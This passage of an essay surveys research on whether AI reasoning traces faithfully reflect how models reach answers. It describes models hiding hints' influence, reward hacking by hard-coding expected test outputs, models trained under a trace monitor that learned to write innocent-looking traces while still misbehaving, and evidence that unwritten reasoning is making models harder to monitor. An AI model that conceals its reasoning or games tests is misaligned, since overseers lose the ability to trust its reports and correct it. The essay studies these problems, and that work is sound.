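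The results depend heavily on the standard used to score the traces. Young also scored them by a second method, which accepted any trace with a telltale phrase such as "the professor said" and sent the rest to a panel of three models. This raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. Sonnet, by contrast, had to judge whether the model's argument depended on the hint. A model that writes "The professor thinks C, but let me work it out", and then gives a poor argument for C, has mentioned the hint without admitting its influence.

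Young also searched the traces and final answers separately for words related to the hints. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hints' influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a user who sees only the answer misses much of what they could learn from the trace.

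These rates show how much Ana can conclude from silence. Suppose that, before she reads the trace, the probability that her remark swayed the model is $s$, and that a swayed model acknowledges this with probability $m$. If a model that wasn't swayed never claims to have been, then

$$P(\text{swayed} \mid \text{no acknowledgement}) = \frac{s(1-m)}{1-sm}$$

Silence lowers the probability from $s = 0.5$ to 0.2 if the model acknowledges three-quarters of such influences, but only to 0.43 if it acknowledges a quarter. In both cases, an acknowledgment would be much stronger evidence than silence.

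### How training affects what models disclose

Chen and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded exploiting hints. The models learned to exploit them but mentioned this in fewer than 2% of their traces. Rewarding only the answer doesn't train a model to describe its shortcuts, and rewarding harmless-looking traces can train it to hide them. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others in which models trained under a monitor that read their traces learned to write innocent-looking ones while they continued to misbehave.

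Jia and colleagues tried to train models to route more information through the trace. They gave a small model arithmetic problems along with a guess from "a Stanford professor" that was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the guess and seldom mentioned it. They then changed training so that only positions in the trace contributed directly to the weight updates. The guessed number now appeared in the trace far more often, and the model resisted more of the wrong guesses. A trace could include the number without revealing where it came from. But when the researchers changed the number in either the question or the trace, the answers no longer leaned towards the version in the question, as they had after ordinary training.

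They also had models repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing tests that the models could see. The models learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, they almost never revealed this in their traces, but three of the four modified methods made them reveal it much more often. The models kept cheating, but someone reading the traces would have been more likely to notice. In a last test, a 7-billion-weight model trained on mathematics without any hints still followed wrong hints as often as before. It kept mentioning them explicitly at a steady rate during the modified training, but did so less often during ordinary training. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't inevitably produce unfaithful traces, at least in models of this size.

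### Unfaithful traces without planted hints

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful traces in answers to ordinary questions, without planted hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one thing is bigger than another and whether the second is bigger than the first. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a reasonable-looking argument each time. At least one of the arguments had to be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something about the form of the question had determined the answer.

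They also found that models sometimes correct errors without mentioning them. In an example that Barez and colleagues adapt, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. The answer is right, but following the written steps would have given a different one. Other researchers produced similar silent recoveries by planting errors. On difficult competition problems, models sometimes made a nonsensical simplification but still reached the correct answer.

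Such cases are easier to detect than a hidden influence, and they mislead in a more limited way, because a reader can see the gap in the text without access to the model. A reader who spots the jump from 16 to 13 knows that the text omits something, but Ana could not tell from her trace that her remark had played a part.

### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments misclassify incomplete traces as unfaithful. A transformer does many things in parallel, so any written account of its work has to leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result that when a hint changed the answers of three small models, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention it. They then ran further tests on the traces that left out the hint.

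In one test, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. This changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so those traces had affected the answer. In another test, they had the models answer each question 128 times. If the models left out the hint only because they were compressing their reasoning, some of the traces should mention it. For the hint about a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it approached 90% for Gemma but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a data tag containing the answer or a black square marking it.

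They also separated two routes by which a hint could affect the answer. Let $x$ be the original question and $c$ the trace the model wrote for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the trace that resulted. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

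To measure the direct effect, the hint is added to the model's input, but the trace is still the one it wrote without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, the input is the original question with the trace the model wrote under the hint's influence. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models, and sometimes larger than the direct effect, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. Part of the hint's influence therefore passed through the trace.

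This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such traces are written after the fact and have no effect on the answer, but a weaker one to someone who thinks they mislead. Suppose an expert witness writes a one-sided report because one of the parties is paying her. The report may well sway the court, even though it doesn't mention the payment. Similarly, a trace can carry a hint's influence to the answer without disclosing that influence. The repeated attempts have a similar limit, since Ana reads only one trace, not sixteen.

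Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge also recognised only 31% of the traces that people had identified as mentioning the hint. The researchers repeated the first test, along with one that made the model unlearn individual steps, on traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint experiments can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount is dangerous when people rely on traces in medicine or law. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and by its count 21.7% built methods or safety arguments on the assumption that traces show what the model computed.

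The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete trace can be informative. They disagree partly about what a trace has to show. A hint missing from the trace matters little if Ana wants to know whether the arithmetic contributed to the answer, but it matters a great deal if she wants to know whether anything else did. She can't learn that from the trace alone.

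### Comparing the text with the activations

By studying the network, researchers can check a trace against something other than more text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. Lindsey's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intervention could have contradicted their explanation, but the result was consistent with it.

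They used the same approach on the sum 36 + 59. One set of features estimated the total from something near 36 and something near 60, while others handled the exact digits. But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had presumably learned this explanation from descriptions of how people add.

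That description came after the answer, so it couldn't have produced the answer. It shows that a model can be wrong about its own methods, but not that a trace written before an answer plays no part in producing it. Their other example is more relevant to traces. They gave the model a hard problem that involved multiplying a cosine by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. Internally, it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to find the cosine value that would give the suggested answer. Each line of the trace supports the next, but the model settled the lines in the reverse order.

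To trace the features, the researchers trained a more readable substitute network to imitate the original. Šekrst and Geld point out that two networks can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. Testing a change on the original model reduces the worry that the substitute works differently, but the features that researchers manipulate still belong to the substitute. The method also takes a lot of human effort for every prompt, so nobody could apply it to all of a model's traces.

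Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to automate the comparison. For each stage of a trace and each layer of the network, their method estimates which words the activations make the model more likely to write, at that point and later. They compared pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful by a benchmark and the other labelled unfaithful, and trained a classifier on the differences. In the faithful traces, the estimated words stayed close to the problem and shifted towards checking near the end. In the unfaithful traces, they shifted early towards explaining and reporting.

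With the model Qwen3, the classifier averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.749 across five sets of questions, where guessing would give 0.5. A language model that judged the same traces from the text alone averaged 0.575. This large improvement suggests that the activations contain evidence of unfaithfulness that the text doesn't. But the classifier learned from the benchmarks' labels, so it applies whatever standard of faithfulness those labels reflect.

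A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into English. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to recover the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the recovered activations accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

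Šekrst and Geld argue that this shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, which a false description could also do. Suppose the first copy always wrote "The user is angry" when the model was about to correct an arithmetic mistake. The second copy could learn what that sentence stood for and recover the activation perfectly. A trace in which every number is ten too high has the same problem. The designers guard against this by keeping the descriptions close to ordinary summaries and by checking important findings in other ways. In one check, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in descriptions of a model that was planning a rhyme, and used the difference to adjust its activations. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. Checks like this make such a description evidence, and a trace needs them for the same reason.

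### People's explanations of their own choices

People also misreport why they do things. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation without intending to deceive.

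Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by applying a general theory of why someone would make it, instead of observing how they made it. The shoppers who praised the fabric gave a plausible reason for preferring a pair of stockings, and the model that described carrying the 1 similarly gave a plausible account of addition. An observer who had seen only the question and the answer could have come up with either explanation.

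So an unfaithful explanation doesn't prove that no reasoning took place. Someone who gives the wrong account of how she added two numbers has still added them, and Siegel's customer at the post office can judge on good evidence that the clerk is kind, even if she can't identify that evidence. If we accept that people who confabulate still reason, we can't consistently treat confabulation as proof that models don't. Nor does the stockings experiment show that people are always wrong about their reasons. When someone works out a long sum on paper, we have good evidence that she used the written figures, because she could hardly have got the answer without them.

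Barez and colleagues argue that we should still hold traces to a higher standard than people's explanations. When a person's reasons matter, as in court, we can check them against documents and other evidence, but people often use traces without any such check. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, to keep its aims out of the text, whereas people aren't usually trained to separate what they think from what they report. It is also legitimate for researchers to inspect a model's activations, while nobody may inspect a person's thoughts at will. These are good reasons to demand more of a trace when we rely on it, but they aren't evidence about whether the model that wrote it was reasoning.

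### Reasoning without a written trace

The best general reason to trust a trace is that a model can't solve some problems without one. When it solves such a problem, the trace must contain at least some of what it used. This argument applies only to problems the model can't solve without writing, and the range of those problems has been changing quickly.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long they would take a strong competition student, the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best of the earlier models tested solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill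 and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study by Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues, helps to explain the change. They report that models reason better without a trace when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately, and that some changes to the architecture also improve reasoning without a trace. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. It also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which would let it take more steps in sequence before it has to write anything.

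Language models are trained primarily to predict text better, so developers can't easily give up better prediction to keep traces informative. The research on answer timing found that a model's answer to an easy question is often fixed before the trace begins, and more questions become easy enough for this to happen as models improve.

Written traces may also become less revealing. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their traces as reassuring, because models with little control can't easily keep things out of their traces. Later tests by the AI Security Institute found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content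 out in ordinary use. The OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can each increase models' control over their traces. It describes such control and unwritten reasoning as imperfect indicators of how well a trace can be monitored.

Long traces still have some value as evidence. A problem that would take a strong student several days is far harder than anything these tests show a model can solve without writing, so the model probably has to rely on the text for some of the work. Ana's question would take that student less than a minute. A model like Astra doesn't need the trace to answer it, so the correction from 15:25 to 15:45 would be weak evidence of how it reached the answer that she would be late.
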